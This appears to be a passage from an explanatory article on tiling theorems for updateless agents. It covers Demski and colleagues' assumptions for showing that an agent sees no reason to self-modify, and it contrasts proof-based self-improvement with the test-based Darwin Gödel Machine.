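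In UDT 1.0, the agent chooses each action separately when the time comes, so its choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose it chooses between a green and a red button twice, and gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it chooses red now. The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming *Policy Coordination*, which says that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good taken singly. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

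Their third theorem has the agent reason about its own decision procedure. It makes five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modifying action fixes what the agent will do in response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force further self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: such an action is worth the same as pretending to perform it, if the agent was going to respond in the fixed way anyway.
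- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: if the agent's other choice comes from a search for the best pair of actions, it expects to do at least as well as if it knew the result of the search.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the action it would choose on its own for the other observation also belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will choose whichever action has the highest expected utility, though it need not know which one that is.

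The proof uses Fine-Grained Fairness to show that a self-modification is worth no more than the best pair of actions the agent could take without it. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the agent expects to do at least that well if its other choice comes from the search for the best pair. The last two assumptions imply that its other choice will come from that search anyway. So the agent has no reason to prefer the self-modification.

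The argument depends mostly on the assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. It plays the same part as uniform reflection does in the agent's argument for approving a successor, because it lets the agent infer that if its later calculation will select an action, that action is as good as the calculation indicates. The agent doesn't derive this trust from anything weaker.

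An agent that knew the result of every calculation, a property called logical omniscience, would have no difficulty with this assumption. But it would also know what its later self was going to do, so it would not need to trust it. An agent with limited computing power does need to trust its later self, but nobody has shown that the assumption holds for such an agent. In the proof, the agent also reasons as if it knew its own expected utilities exactly, which the 2013 result shows is impossible in general. A variant of the theorem in an appendix uses the related assumptions *Faith in Argmax* and *Naive Action Coordination* and has the same difficulty.

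Demski and colleagues hope to replace omniscience with something like logical induction. But an updateless agent bases all its choices on its earliest probabilities, and an inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. The agent also has to assign probabilities to the belief states it might later be in, and a full description of one of those states is longer than any sentence the inductor has yet given a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way to extend the probabilities to these longer sentences. Martín Soto suggests requiring that an agent confident of "for every x, φ(x)" be just as confident of each φ(c), however long the name c is. An earlier attempt by Soto and Demski produced a version of updateless decision theory but no tiling theorem, and Demski and colleagues only conjecture that the new conditions will be enough.

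### Testing instead of proving

Some programs that rewrite themselves test their changes instead of proving them beneficial or calculating their expected utility. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces the proof with testing. It uses a language model to edit its own code, tries out the new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of working versions from which to build others.

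Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a program from accepting changes to itself when they pass tests, because the program never has to prove that its successors reason correctly. But a test covers only the tasks in it, so a change that passes may still do harm on other tasks. If every change has a 99% chance of being harmless and the risks are independent, the chance that 100 changes are all harmless is about 37%. An archive of earlier versions lets the program undo a harmful change, but only if some test reveals the harm.
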